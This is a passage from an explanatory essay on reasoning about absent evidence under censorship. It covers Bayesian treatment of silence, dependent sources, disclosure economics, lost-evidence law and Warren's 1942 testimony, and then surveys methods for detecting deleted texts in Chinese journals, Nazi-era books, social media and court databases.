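These diagrams can't represent every kind of missingness. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) points out that no graph can represent Rubin's original definition of "missing at random", because that definition applies separately to each pattern of missing values. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), which uses the diagrams for AI systems that must plan with some observations missing, adds that they cannot express a dependence that holds only in some circumstances. For example, if a censor removes reports of killings only before elections, one can draw an arrow from the killing to R, but the arrow won't show that the killing affects R only before elections.

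### Ten newspapers, one censor

With s at 0.5, one newspaper's silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.525/0.99, or 0.53. Someone who treats the silence of ten newspapers as independent evidence will apply that ratio ten times and conclude that the chance of a killing is about 1 in 5,000.

The value of s can't be applied to each newspaper independently, because the ban binds all ten or none of them. The two cases need separate treatment. If the press is free and each newspaper would report a killing with probability 0.90 regardless of the others, all ten would miss it about once in ten billion times, so that case can be ignored. If the ban is in force and all ten print what the ministry sends them, they stay silent together with probability 0.95. The probability of ten silences after a real killing is therefore 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475, compared with 0.525 for one silence.

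If the chance of any false report stays at 0.01, the probability of a killing is 5.1% when ten newspapers are silent, compared with 5.6% when one is. Nine thousand more silent newspapers would make no noticeable difference, because the first ten already rule out an oversight by a free press and further silence can't rule out suppression.

The result depends somewhat on how the censor works. If each newspaper had an independent 5% chance of getting a report past the ministry, ten silences would bring the probability down to 3.3%, still far above 1 in 5,000.

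Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general problem for sources that give numerical estimates. They found that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where all n sources are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ, that smaller number is

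n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, ten sources are worth 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 1.25. The formula is only a rough guide to newspapers, because silence isn't a numerical estimate, but it shows how quickly extra sources can stop adding information.

The silence of one foreign newspaper beyond the censor's reach can be stronger evidence than the silence of nine domestic ones, even if its coverage is fairly poor. Suppose it would report only three in ten killings while the ban is in force, and almost never reports a false one. Its silence, added to that of the ten domestic newspapers, lowers the probability from 5.1% to 3.6%. Before counting silent sources, it helps to ask who could have silenced each of them, and whether they copy from one another or from the same news agency.

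When villages share a censor, more silence can raise the probability of a killing. Silence about one village hardly affects s, the probability of suppression, moving it from 0.5 to 0.52. But suppose there are twenty villages, each with a well-founded prior of 10%, and the text reports no killings in any of them. A free press would probably have reported at least one, so the probability of suppression rises to 0.86, and the probability of a killing in any one village rises from 5.6% to 8.4%. It stays below the prior because the extra silence only weakens the case that nothing happened. The result also depends heavily on the 10% being right, since the area might just be peaceful.

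### Reporting a range when s is unknown

There is some justification for setting an unknown s to 0.5 when considering a single event. The formula is linear in s, so only the average of s matters, and someone who thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely has an average of 0.5 and gets 5.6%. Someone else may reasonably have an average of 0.2 and get 2.9%. These two people disagree only about the press, but a reader can't tell that from a single figure.

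When data are missing not at random, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding out more about why they are missing or running what-if analyses to see how much the result changes. For the village, a what-if analysis gives a probability between 1.1% and 9.6%, depending on whether a ban was in force. If there is evidence of a ban, such as reporters in prison, s might plausibly lie between 0.6 and 0.9, which would narrow the range to 6.4% to 8.8%.

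Someone who only needs to know whether a killing is more likely than not doesn't need to estimate s, since every value of s gives a probability below 10%. If the prior is instead 50%, perhaps because a refugee has described a killing there, the probability ranges from 9% to 49% and depends almost entirely on s. A model that gave one number without mentioning the press law would then leave out the most important part of its answer.

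Coverage under a ban is also uncertain. If the ban stops only half the reports that a free press would have printed, the result when suppression is certain is 5.8% instead of 9.6%. A range that varies only s will therefore often be too narrow, and it is worth varying the ban's effectiveness as well.

### Brewer's objection

Brewer's defence of treating missing evidence as evidence of absence, even where there was little hope of finding any, also counts against relying on this calculation alone. A geologist who did so would regard most gaps in the oldest rocks as negligible and not investigate them. But Brewer argues that missing evidence becomes strong evidence of absence only after researchers have looked for other explanations and found none, and that they have little reason to look unless they first treat the gap as meaningful.

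Stern's work on plate movement is an example of such a search. Three kinds of rock that mark plate movement are missing from the early record, and erosion might have destroyed them. Stern replies that erosion affects each kind differently, so heavy erosion should have disrupted the pattern in which they become common or rare together, but the pattern is intact. Brewer notes that this test would miss a process that destroyed all three equally. The same check on human records would compare newspapers, court files and hospital registers, and it could miss a censor with power over all of them.

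Brewer also responds to the likely objection that acting as if a hypothesis were true is too subjective to count as evidence. Bayesians themselves often define a probability as a willingness to bet, which is a readiness to act as if something were true.

Much of this seems right, and the formula can accommodate it. Ruling out other explanations lowers s. If an investigation lowers s from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability of a killing falls from 5.6% to 2.0%, so the silence becomes stronger evidence that there was no killing. But that added strength comes from the investigation, which could instead have raised s. After one silence, a conclusive inquiry has a 48% chance of finding a free press, which would lower the probability of a killing to 1.1%, and a 52% chance of finding a ban, which would raise it to 9.6%. The weighted average of these outcomes is 5.6%, the same as the probability before the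 inquiry. Someone who acts from the start as if there had been no killing is counting on the inquiry to find a free press, which is slightly less likely than not.

The betting definition doesn't support the stronger reading either. Being willing to bet at 17 to 1 that nothing happened is different from acting as if nothing had. A geologist can treat the two as the same for a while, since a wrong working assumption wastes only some months of research. In any case, the gap between 1.1% and 9.6% is reason enough to find out whether there was a ban, without assuming that the village was peaceful.

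## Deciding when signs of suppression support the event

If a ban on reporting killings is certainly in force, silence leaves the chance of a killing in the example village at 9.6%, just below where it started. To raise that estimate, a reader needs another observation that is more probable if the killing happened than if it didn't. A removed article or an official's refusal to answer a question may qualify, but newspapers withdraw articles for many reasons, and officials who know nothing also stay silent.

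### What a deleted article is worth

A trace of removal is a sign that a record once existed or would normally exist, such as a skipped page number. Suppose that, under the ban, the newspaper's archive contains such a trace for 40% of the silent villages where a killing occurred and 5% of those where none occurred. The likelihood ratio is then 0.40/0.05, or 8. Of the 986 silent villages in the earlier count, 95 had a killing and 891 did not. There would be traces for 38 of the first group and about 45 of the second, so 46% of the villages with a trace had a killing.

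Searching a village and finding no trace lowers the probability of a killing, but only to 6.3%, because 57 of the 903 villages without a trace had a killing. The drop is small because most killings in this example leave no trace.

The 46% depends heavily on the 5%, which is easy to set too low because deletions leave traces in peaceful villages too. Censors remove false rumours of killings as well as true reports, since either can start a riot. They also remove harmless material, because a keyword filter aimed at killings will catch film reviews and a nervous editor may pull anything that mentions the police.

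| Chance of a trace if nothing happened | Likelihood ratio of a trace | Probability of a killing if a trace is found | Probability if none is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 46% | 6.3% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 18% | 7.4% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

In the last row, a trace shows only that a censor was active. As before, proof of a long-standing ban can't raise the probability above 9.6%.

When a government imposes a press ban in response to killings, the ban is itself evidence of a killing, so the date of a press law can matter as much as its wording. In the earlier example of such a government, a ban was in force in 5% of ordinary weeks but followed 80% of killings. Learning that a ban is in force this week therefore provides evidence of a killing with a likelihood ratio of 16. Together with the silence, it raises the chance of a killing from 10% to 63%.

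### When the silent party knows the answer

Sometimes a person is asked about a claim and does not reply. Young and colleagues found that readers took a minister's silence as a sign that a damaging claim was true, and they built a model of why this can be reasonable. The model is a Bayesian network, a cause-and-effect diagram like those of Mohan and Pearl, with a table of probabilities for each quantity.

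In the network, an expert source believes whatever is true, and a non-expert has no belief. What a source says depends on its belief, which answer it wants people to accept, how strongly it wants this, and how much it would lose by saying something false (the accuracy constraint). A source says what it believes if it has no strong bias or if the truth suits it. If the truth is unwelcome, a biased source lies when it would lose little by lying and stays silent when it would lose a lot.

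Suppose a claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and there is an 80% chance each that a politician is strongly biased, wants people to reject the claim, would face serious consequences for lying, and is an expert. Under the network's tables, the chance of silence is 58% if the claim is true and 27% if it is false, so silence raises the claim's probability to 68%. If the chance of expertise is only 20%, silence raises it to 53%, because the politician may not know whether the claim is true.

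A gag has a similar effect. Young and colleagues suggest adding a quantity for overriding reasons not to speak, such as a pending court case. If there is a 90% chance that some rule would keep the expert politician silent whatever the truth, silence raises the probability of the claim from 50% to only 51%. The same applies to an editor who knows exactly what happened but is under a press ban.

To test the network, Young and colleagues asked 49 other people how biased, expert and constrained they expected the politician to be in each situation. They fed those answers into the network and compared its output with the judgements of the 325 participants who had read about the silence. Across the eight versions of the story, the predictions explained 98% of the variation in the average judgement, and the typical error was under two percentage points. The fit is very close, but it rests on only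 eight averages, and individuals varied more. It also shows only that people reason roughly as the network does, since the study did not test whether real politicians' silences follow the truth.

The team's first experiment fitted the network's predictions less well. 185 people read about Keith, who said nothing when asked whether a colleague, Carl, had committed some offence at work. If Keith was Carl's friend, readers responded as the network predicts. If Keith was Carl's enemy, his silence counted more in Carl's favour when he rarely saw Carl or was at a party. The network predicts that it should have counted most when Keith worked with Carl daily or was speaking at an official enquiry. The team suspects that readers expected some loyalty between colleagues, but hasn't found a version of the network that reproduces the result. So even in a simple office story, readers may think of a reason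 for silence that the analyst left out.

### Parties that could publish and don't

Economists have studied what happens when a party can show evidence it holds and knows that others will draw conclusions if it does not. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more if the customer buys more. He may conceal any of the data but cannot falsify it. Milgrom proves that if both sides act in their own interest and the customer understands the salesman's strategy correctly, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. He would gain nothing by withholding data, because the customer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

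Suppose each police station has a file showing between zero and four deaths in custody, all five numbers are equally common, and every station wants the public to believe its number is low. If all of them stay silent, the public assumes the average, two. Stations with zero or one death then do better by publishing. The average among the rest is now three, so those with two deaths publish as well. The remaining stations average 3.5, so those with three deaths also publish. This process, which economists call unraveling, leaves only the stations with four deaths, which have nothing to gain by publishing, so the public can read silence as four.

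The inference from silence requires the public to know that the station has a file. Milgrom assumed that the customer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and left the case where the customer can't tell for later work. Ronald Dye took up that case in 1985. Parties with bad evidence can then withhold it and pass for parties that have none, as *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) describes. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) adds that this also requires that a party without evidence can't prove it has none.

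Suppose that half of the stations never kept a file, and that these stations average two deaths, the same as the others. Stations whose files show zero, one or two deaths still publish, but those with three or four now stay silent. Out of 100 stations, 70 are silent, and 50 of those have no file. The silent stations average about 2.4 deaths, so the public should raise its estimate for a silent station from 2 to 2.4, rather than to 4.

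The unraveling also stops when publishing is a burden, according to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), because parties with fairly bad evidence find that showing it isn't worth the trouble. For a state archive, the burden could be a legal review or the precedent of having opened one file. All of these models assume that the silent party cares what its audience concludes. If a ministry never publishes police files, whatever is in them, the public can't learn anything about a file's contents from the fact that it was withheld.

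A missing record is most suspicious when a particular office must have it, could easily release it, and releases similar records when they are favourable. For example, the gap is suspicious if a police force publishes its custody register every January and skips one year. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the local newspaper, which may have neither the evidence nor the freedom to print it.

### Lost evidence in court

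Courts face the same problem when a party to a lawsuit no longer has a document it should have kept. They may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt that party. American courts used to disagree about how much fault this required. According to *Rule 37(e)*, an article on the law of lost electronic evidence, several federal appeals courts had held that negligence could be enough.

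In December 2015 a revised Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure settled the matter for electronic records. The rule, which the e-Discovery Team blog reproduces with the drafting committee's commentary, applies when a party should have preserved information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures just enough to repair the harm. Harsher measures require that the party intended to keep the information from the other side. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavourable, tell a jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party. Allman (2024) calls this a requirement of specific intent. The revision did not change the law on physical evidence, so in some courts a carelessly lost notebook could still count against its owner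 in a way that a carelessly lost email couldn't.

The intent requirement makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. A careless clerk is about as likely to delete a harmless email as a damaging one, so a careless deletion has a ratio near 1. Someone who deletes an email to keep it from an opponent has probably read it, or at least fears what it contains, so the deletion suggests that the email was damaging. Punishing negligence may encourage people to look after their records, but a negligent loss is weak evidence of what the records contained.

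Intent also matters when files are missing from an archive. Suppose a ministry's published schedule calls for shredding police files after seven years. Files shredded on schedule are no evidence of a killing, but files shredded after one year, a week after a family asked to see them, are evidence. Even then, the presumption goes beyond the evidence if it assumes that the files recorded this killing, since they might have shown bribes or an informer's name instead. A court can accept the risk of being wrong because it is partly imposing a penalty, but someone estimating the probability of a killing has to allow for everything else the ministry might have wanted to hide.

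### Earl Warren's ominous sign

Treating silence as suspicious can lead to serious mistakes. In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, a US House committee held hearings in San Francisco on whether to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. Nobody had found any sabotage by Japanese Americans. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*, Warren, who later became Chief Justice of the United States, called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He said it convinced him, perhaps more than anything else, that a fifth column (a hidden group of enemy helpers) had timed its sabotage for a later date.

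Warren argued that real saboteurs would wait for an attack, since small acts beforehand would put California on its guard. The committee's chairman agreed that they would be fools to reveal themselves early. A fifth column might well produce weeks of calm, then. But the essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, which takes the case from a 1988 book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, points out that calm is even more likely if there is no fifth column. However patient the saboteurs, the likelihood ratio of "no sabotage" can't exceed 1, so the calm could not be evidence that they existed.

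Warren's intuition is partly right, which may be why the mistake is tempting. An example with invented starting probabilities has three possibilities: no fifth column (80%), an impulsive one that has an 80% chance of showing itself within ten weeks (10%), and a disciplined one that always waits (10%). After ten quiet weeks, the probability of the impulsive group falls to 2%. The probability of the disciplined group, which is the one Warren feared, rises slightly, from 10% to 11%. But the probability of any fifth column falls from 20% to 13%, and the disciplined group is still one-eighth as probable as no group at all.

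A general rule catches this kind of error. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(¬E) × P(H | ¬E)

Conservation of expected evidence is the rule that the present probability of H equals the average of its probabilities after seeing E and after not seeing E, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If seeing E would raise the probability, not seeing it must lower it, as with the bear tracks at the cabin. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* notes that the sizes must balance too, so a small chance of strong evidence one way goes with a large chance of weak evidence the other way. In the village, a search has an 8.4% chance of finding a trace, which would raise the probability by 36 points, and a 91.6% chance of finding none, which would lower it by 3.3 points. Multiplying each change by its chance gives about 3 points in both cases.

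If ten weeks without sabotage had made a fifth column more probable, then sabotage, such as setting fire to an aircraft factory, would have had to make one less probable. Warren came close to saying this when he argued that sporadic sabotage would have alerted the state and prevented anything worse. But his argument is about whether a fifth column would succeed, not whether one exists.

Warren's theory also implied that sabotage would come with an attack, and Pearl Harbor had already tested this. The National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066*, a chapter from a later federal inquiry, reports that the attackers received no help from sabotage or a fifth column. Curtis Munson, a businessman who gathered intelligence for President Roosevelt, made this point at the time. But Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, told reporters after a visit to Hawaii that a fifth column had done very effective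 work there. Military censors controlled the news from the islands, which hid evidence of innocence and gave his unfounded remark great weight. Another chapter on the National Park Service site describes how defenders of Japanese Americans, who didn't know the facts either, fell back on arguing that those on the mainland were more loyal than those in Hawaii.

Warren drew a second conclusion from silence. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about disloyalty, and found it almost unbelievable that none had. But Warren also testified that Washington had told local officers to leave such investigations to the FBI, so the offices he asked had little reason to receive these reports. The reports existed elsewhere, because Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer in southern California, had built a network of informants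 among American-born Japanese, which he shared with the FBI.

The government removed more than 100,000 people from their homes. Warren later wrote that it was wrong to act "without positive evidence of disloyalty" (quoted in the Virginia Quarterly Review).

### Tests to set before looking

In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), the philosopher Brian Keeley does not rule out explaining missing evidence by a cover-up. He observes that believers in a conspiracy can treat evidence against their theory as evidence for it, since conspirators would plant such evidence, but he doesn't think this alone refutes them. Physicists can demand that a theory be open to refutation because particles don't try to mislead them, whereas people with secrets do. The Watergate and Iran-Contra conspirators, for example, hid what they had done.

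Keeley objects to what happens as time passes and investigations find nothing. To maintain the theory, its believers have to add more and more people and institutions to the plot. Eventually they distrust so many sources that they have little basis left for believing anything about public life, including whatever first made them suspicious. Keeley's argument doesn't give an exact point at which to stop, but one can estimate how much distrust the theory requires.

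Suppose that a newspaper, a hospital and a foreign embassy are all silent about a killing that any of them would normally have reported. A reader might think there is a 50% chance that the ministry controls the newspaper, a 20% chance that it also controls the hospital if it controls the newspaper, and a 10% chance that it also controls the embassy if it controls the other two. The chance that it controls all three is then 1%. Their joint silence therefore cuts the odds of a killing to about a hundredth of what they were, even though the reader thinks the newspaper is as likely as not to be censored. Someone who answers that the ministry must have silenced the embassy too is making the least likely of the three assumptions.

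Three things are worth writing down before searching for signs of suppression:

1. **The suppressor.** Who had power over this text at the time, would they have known about the killing, and what else might they have wanted to hide? "The authorities" is too vague to check.
2. **The means.** A press law, a court order and a telephone call to an editor reach different sources. Any silent source that the proposed method could not have reached counts against the killing in the ordinary way.
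3. **The expected traces.** What would this method leave behind, how often would it do so after a real killing, and how often do the same traces appear where nothing happened? Places that outsiders have investigated can help with the last figure.

Writing down both probabilities also deals with the objection that a good censor leaves no traces. A reader who believes this may lower the 40% in the village example to 5%. The likelihood ratio is then 1 whether or not the search finds a trace, so an empty search no longer counts against the killing and a trace no longer supports it. The reader can't use 40% after finding a trace and 5% after finding none.

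Choosing the traces in advance matters because a large archive always contains oddities. Suppose a reader looks for twenty kinds of trace, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing in a peaceful village. The chance of finding at least one there is 64%. If a killing would almost certainly have left at least one, finding one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 and raises the probability of a killing from 9.6% to 14%. A reader who forgets the nineteen traces that did not appear will apply the ratio of 8 and get 46%.

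## Finding traces of removal in a body of text

The remaining text seldom shows that anything was deleted, so the usual way to find traces of removal is to compare that text with something the censor did not control. This could be a copy made before the deletions began, or text from another country or period.

### Comparing two copies

The historian Glenn Tiffert was about to throw out his paper copies of articles from two Chinese law journals of the 1950s, *Political-Legal Research* and *Law Science*. His library paid for databases that were supposed to hold the same articles. According to Smith, a China researcher at the Australian National University who interviewed him for a podcast, Tiffert checked the databases on a hunch and found that they didn't match the paper copies. He then compared the printed and online editions of both journals and published the results in *Peering down the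 Memory Hole* (2019).

Sixty-three articles from 1956 to 1958 were missing online. They made up more than 8% of the articles and 11% of the pages, according to Rebecca Tushnet's 2020 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. The missing articles were therefore longer than average, and many had led their issues. Pomfret (2017), in *China's odious manipulation of history is infecting the West*, adds that several issues had lost all their lead articles.

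The online tables of contents showed no gaps. One of the two platforms that carry the journals gives page numbers, so a reader who added them up could have noticed that some were missing. The other platform doesn't, so its users had no way to tell.

Comparing the two platforms with each other would not have helped either, because both lacked the same 63 articles. History News Network's *China's Cover-Up* identifies the platforms as the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, which is connected to Tsinghua University, and the government-sponsored National Social Sciences Database. A second copy is useful only if whoever altered the first could not also alter the second, and the paper copies met that condition.

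Identical gaps don't prove censorship, since one database may have copied its files from the other, mistakes included. But two other facts make an accident unlikely. The articles had long been available in both databases before they disappeared (Tiffert doesn't know when), so the scanners had not skipped them. The losses also followed a pattern. Articles by scholars who had absorbed Western ideas and come into conflict with the party were almost always missing, and phrases such as "rule of law" and "rightist elements" seemed to prompt removal. If accidents had destroyed 8% of the articles at random, an author with five articles would have had about a three-in-a-million chance of losing all five.

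#### How the deletions change the history

In 1956 Mao Zedong's government invited criticism in the Hundred Flowers Movement. The government soon turned on the critics and labelled over half a million people "rightists". In the printed journals, legal scholars first debated whether courts should be independent, whether defendants should be presumed innocent, and whether a socialist state could inherit older law. The journals then abruptly began printing denunciations of these ideas and the people who sympathised with them.

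The deletions removed most of one side of that debate. A researcher who used only the databases might conclude that few Chinese lawyers of the 1950s wanted independent courts. They would probably also underestimate the persecution of those who did, because the deletions removed part of the record of it. The most heavily censored author was the legal scholar Yang Zhaolong, who was sentenced to a dozen years in prison, according to beSpacific's *On The Fragility of Our Knowledge Base*.

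This can take very few deletions. The two journals printed somewhat under 800 articles in those three years. Suppose 50 of them discussed independent courts, 30 in favour and 20 against. A censor who removed 25 of the 30 favourable articles would delete only about 3% of the journals' articles, but would reduce support from 60% of the articles on the subject to 20%.

#### An imitation censor

Tiffert also built an algorithm to pick out the articles the censors had removed, and reported a 95% success rate. He concludes in his abstract, quoted in the blog post *two quotations on memory holes, present and future*, that machine learning models can now accurately reproduce human censors' choices.

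How impressive 95% is depends on what it measures. The censors left about 92% of the articles alone, so a program that marked every article as safe would be right about 92% of the time. Finding 95% of the deleted articles with few false alarms would be much harder. Either way, a program can imitate the censors only if their choices followed a pattern in the articles, which is further evidence that the deletions were not accidental. A censor could also use such a program to automate much of the work.

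Such a program could help a researcher decide which articles to check first. Suppose a journal printed 1,000 articles, a censor removed 10 from the online edition, and the program catches 95% of removed articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would flag about 59 articles, including 9 or 10 of the removed ones, and the researcher could start with those instead of checking all 1,000. But the program has to run on the printed articles, so it can't find a deletion where no copy survives.

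#### When copies are hard to find

Some removals are easier to notice. Tiffert found that 87% of the pages of another legal journal, *Studies in Law*, were missing for 1978 and 1979, when China was rebuilding its legal system. The databases also lack entire issues of *People's Judicature*, the official publication of the courts. Anyone who knows how often a journal came out can spot a missing issue without a copy of it.

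Removals can sometimes be found by comparing what the same website shows in different countries. In 2017 Cambridge University Press removed 315 articles and book reviews from the edition of *The China Quarterly* available to subscribers in China. Readers elsewhere still had them, and the press restored them after academics protested. According to Jotwell, searches of the official party newspaper's archive can also give different results depending on whether the vendor's servers are inside China. Developers may therefore collect different training text depending on which country's servers they use.

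Comparing an old journal's online edition with the original requires a surviving printed copy. Few complete runs of the two law journals exist outside China, and libraries often store the fragile volumes off-site. Many libraries are also reducing their physical collections because digital versions seem to make them unnecessary. Even a surviving printed edition contains only what its editors were willing to print. If an editor rejected an article out of fear in 1957, it would be missing from both the printed and online editions.

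For web text, an older crawl can serve as the earlier copy. But Common Crawl only samples most sites, so a page that appears in one crawl and not the next may still be online. A researcher has to visit the address and then find out whether the page has moved.

### Comparing how often a name appears

Censors can also stop people from writing about someone. This leaves no deleted article to recover, but the person's name may appear less often than expected. Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011), in *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, looked for this pattern in about 5.2 million books scanned by Google, roughly 4% of all books ever published. They calculated a name's frequency in each year by dividing its appearances by the total number of words in that year's books.

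The Jewish painter Marc Chagall is one example. From the late 1910s, his name quickly became more common in both English and German books. It kept becoming more common in English, but his full name appeared only once in German books between 1936 and 1944, when the Nazis were suppressing his work. Between 1946 and 1954, it appeared in German books nearly 100 times.

#### The suppression index

To find other victims without knowing their names in advance, the team calculated a suppression index for each person:

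s = frequency in 1933–1945 / expected frequency

The paper defines the expected frequency as the mean of the name's frequencies in 1925–1933 and 1955–1965. An index of 1 means the name appeared as often as expected. The team treated an index below one fifth as strong suppression.

The supplement by Michel and colleagues (2010) gives a slightly different calculation. It assigns the earlier frequency to 1929 and the later one to 1960, draws a straight line between them, and reads off the value for 1939. If a is the earlier frequency and b the later one, then

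expected frequency = (21/31)a + (10/31)b

The earlier period therefore gets about two thirds of the weight. Suppose a name appeared 10 times per billion words before the Nazis took power, 4 times under them and 40 times afterwards. A simple mean gives an expected frequency of 25 and an index of 0.16. The straight line gives 19.7 and an index of 0.20, which is just outside the range for strong suppression. The straight line is fairer to people whose fame was still growing, because nobody would expect their names to be as common in 1939 as they were twenty years later.

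In German, Pablo Picasso had an index of 0.12, so his name appeared about an eighth as often as expected. The architect Walter Gropius, who founded the Bauhaus school, had an index of 0.16. Hermann Maas, a Protestant minister who helped many Jews flee, had an index below 0.01.

In German books, 9.8% of the people studied had an index below one fifth. Another 1.5% had an index above 5, and many of these were Nazis or their supporters. In English books, fewer than 1% of people fell at either extreme. Fame also comes and goes for ordinary reasons, but if such sharp drops were common without censorship, there should have been more of them in English books.

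#### What the expert found

The team hired a guide at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, who had advanced degrees in German and Jewish literature. She received an alphabetical list of the 50 people with the lowest indices and the 50 with the highest, without knowing which were which. She sorted them into people the Nazis had suppressed, people who would have benefited from the regime, and people it did not obviously affect.

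| | 50 lowest indices | 50 highest indices |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 29 | 7 |
| Benefited | 2 | 25 |
| No obvious effect | 19 | 18 |

Of the 36 people she considered suppressed, 29 had low indices, the 81% agreement the team reports. For the people who benefited, agreement was 93%. But someone using the index to search for victims needs to know what share of people with low indices were actually suppressed, which in this test was 29 out of 50, or 58%. Some of the others may have been victims whose cases the guide didn't know about. Still, these were the most extreme names in the study, so a low index is better as a reason to look into someone's life than as proof of suppression.

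Seven suppressed people have high indices. The index counts how often a name appears, whatever the author says about the person, so a propaganda campaign against someone could raise that person's index.

An official ban on an author's books doesn't necessarily stop others from mentioning the author either. The team looked at blacklists that the librarian Wolfgang Hermann had drawn up for the Nazis. Mentions fell by 76% for the listed philosophers and 60% for the political writers, but only 9% for the historians. A blacklist can even include the censor's allies. A 1938 list names Adolf Hitler as a banned author because the Nazis had banned a French edition of *Mein Kampf* with commentary.

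#### Where the index fails

The index can only find people who were already well known. The team began with 56,500 people born between 1800 and 1913 who had Wikipedia biographies. They dropped anyone whose name appeared fewer than five times per billion words in German books of 1925–1933, because chance has too large an effect on rare names. The list would not include a young writer whom the Nazis silenced before her first book, or someone whom they erased so thoroughly that nobody later wrote a biography. The index also can't detect the suppression of an event such as a killing in 1938, because there are no mentions from the 1920s to compare with.

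Permanent suppression is also hard to distinguish from ordinary forgetting. If a name falls from 10 appearances per billion words to 1 and then to 0, the index is about 0.15, close to that of Gropius. The name of a minor politician whose career ended in 1932 could decline in the same way. Chagall's case is much clearer because German authors began using his name again after the war, and English authors had never stopped.

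The amount of text matters too. The Chinese books in the collection contain fewer than 10 million words a year before 1956. A name that normally appears five times per billion words would turn up there about once in twenty years, so several years without it would not be evidence of removal.

The mix of books can change as well. Michel and colleagues warn that the collection reflects what libraries chose to acquire, and that publication dates are less accurate for languages other than English. A book from 1950 misdated to 1940 could hide a period of silence. The collection also leaves out newspapers and other periodicals, where censors might have been stricter or more lenient. The German part includes German-language books published anywhere, including Zurich, where the Nazi censors had no authority. Swiss books that kept mentioning Chagall would make the suppression inside Germany look weaker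 than it was.

Later critics also questioned the mix of books. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds argued in 2015 that the collection resembles a library with one copy of each book, so an obscure author counts for as much as a widely read one. They also showed that scientific texts take up a growing share of it through the twentieth century, which makes other words look rarer. Koplenig examined the German books of the Second World War in 2017 and argued that researchers need to know which books the collection contains before they interpret changes in word frequency. These problems matter more for a 9% drop in mentions of historians than for Chagall, whose name almost disappeared and then returned.

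Researchers could calculate the same index for a training corpus with dated documents. It would be best to compare each name's frequency with its own past frequency before comparing it across languages. Local newspapers mention local politicians more often than foreign newspapers do, so a difference between languages in a single year is weak evidence of censorship.

### Collecting text before anyone deletes it

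Social media posts can disappear within hours, leaving no printed copy. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked whether each post was still online.

A comparison of the deleted posts with those that survived showed that harsh criticism of the government and its leaders often stayed up. Censors concentrated on posts about events where people were gathering or might gather, such as protests, and removed many of these posts even when they supported the government. So a corpus of surviving posts could contain plenty of complaints about officials and still lack most reports of a protest.

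The method depends on collecting posts before they are removed. A system that visits a site once a day has a one in four chance of catching a post that stays up for six hours. It also misses posts that a site's filter blocks before anyone can see them. In a later experiment, King, Pan and Roberts learned what the filters held back by writing their own posts and submitting them to Chinese sites, but this approach can't recover what people were too afraid to write.

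#### China's vanishing court decisions

In 2014 China's Supreme People's Court told courts to put most of their decisions on a public website, China Judgements Online, which held 141 million of them by June 2023. *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern and colleagues, including Roberts, 2023) used a copy of all 42 million decisions that became public between January 2014 and September 2018. With that copy, the team could identify which decisions had disappeared from the site.

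They started with the site's own counts. In August 2020 it listed 6.86 million criminal cases decided between 2013 and 2018. In July 2021 it listed 633,153 fewer, a drop of 9%. The drop was hard to see in the total for all kinds of case, which fell by only 0.8%, because criminal cases are about a tenth of the collection and the number of civil cases rose.

The losses are far more striking by type of crime. These are the figures for some of the cases decided in 2015:

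| Crime | Cases in the team's copy | Cases on the site in July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking quarrels and causing trouble | 23,044 | 0 |
| Illegal business activities | 4,603 | 1 |
| Extortion | 4,152 | 0 |
| Using sects or cults to undermine the law | 613 | 0 |
| Counterfeiting registered trademarks | 1,063 | 598 |

The authorities sometimes charge dissidents and protesters with "picking quarrels", but most of the deleted cases were routine. Liebman and colleagues call this "sensitivity contagion", in which a few sensitive cases lead officials to remove the whole category. The absence of a particular judgment is therefore very weak evidence that it contained anything embarrassing.

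Regional differences can suggest who ordered a removal. Guangdong Province took down all 84 of its trial judgments for trafficking women or children, while Shandong took down only 2 of 196. Provincial officials probably made those decisions. Where almost every case of a crime disappeared across the country, the team thinks the decision was more likely national. The team could not confirm who gave the orders or why, and inferred the reasons by reading more than 1,200 of the cases.

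#### Why counting is not enough

Between July 2021 and July 2022, the number of criminal cases from 2013 to 2018 on the site rose by 2.6%, but the number of trial judgments fell slightly. The increase seems to have come from appeals and decisions on reducing sentences, many of which courts had only recently posted, rather than from officials putting removed decisions back. For 2016, the site had more trial judgments than the team's copy because courts kept uploading old cases after the team stopped copying.

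New material can therefore hide removals, and the only sure check is to look for individual documents. For each crime it studied, the team randomly sampled 50 cases (or took all of them, if there were fewer) and searched the site for each one by case number, names or other details.

The search menu can also mislead. It leaves out more than fifty crimes, including every crime under the heading of harming state security. The team checked four of the omitted crimes and found that most of the sampled judgments were still online. A crawler that finds pages through the menu would miss those judgments, and a developer might wrongly conclude that officials had deleted them.

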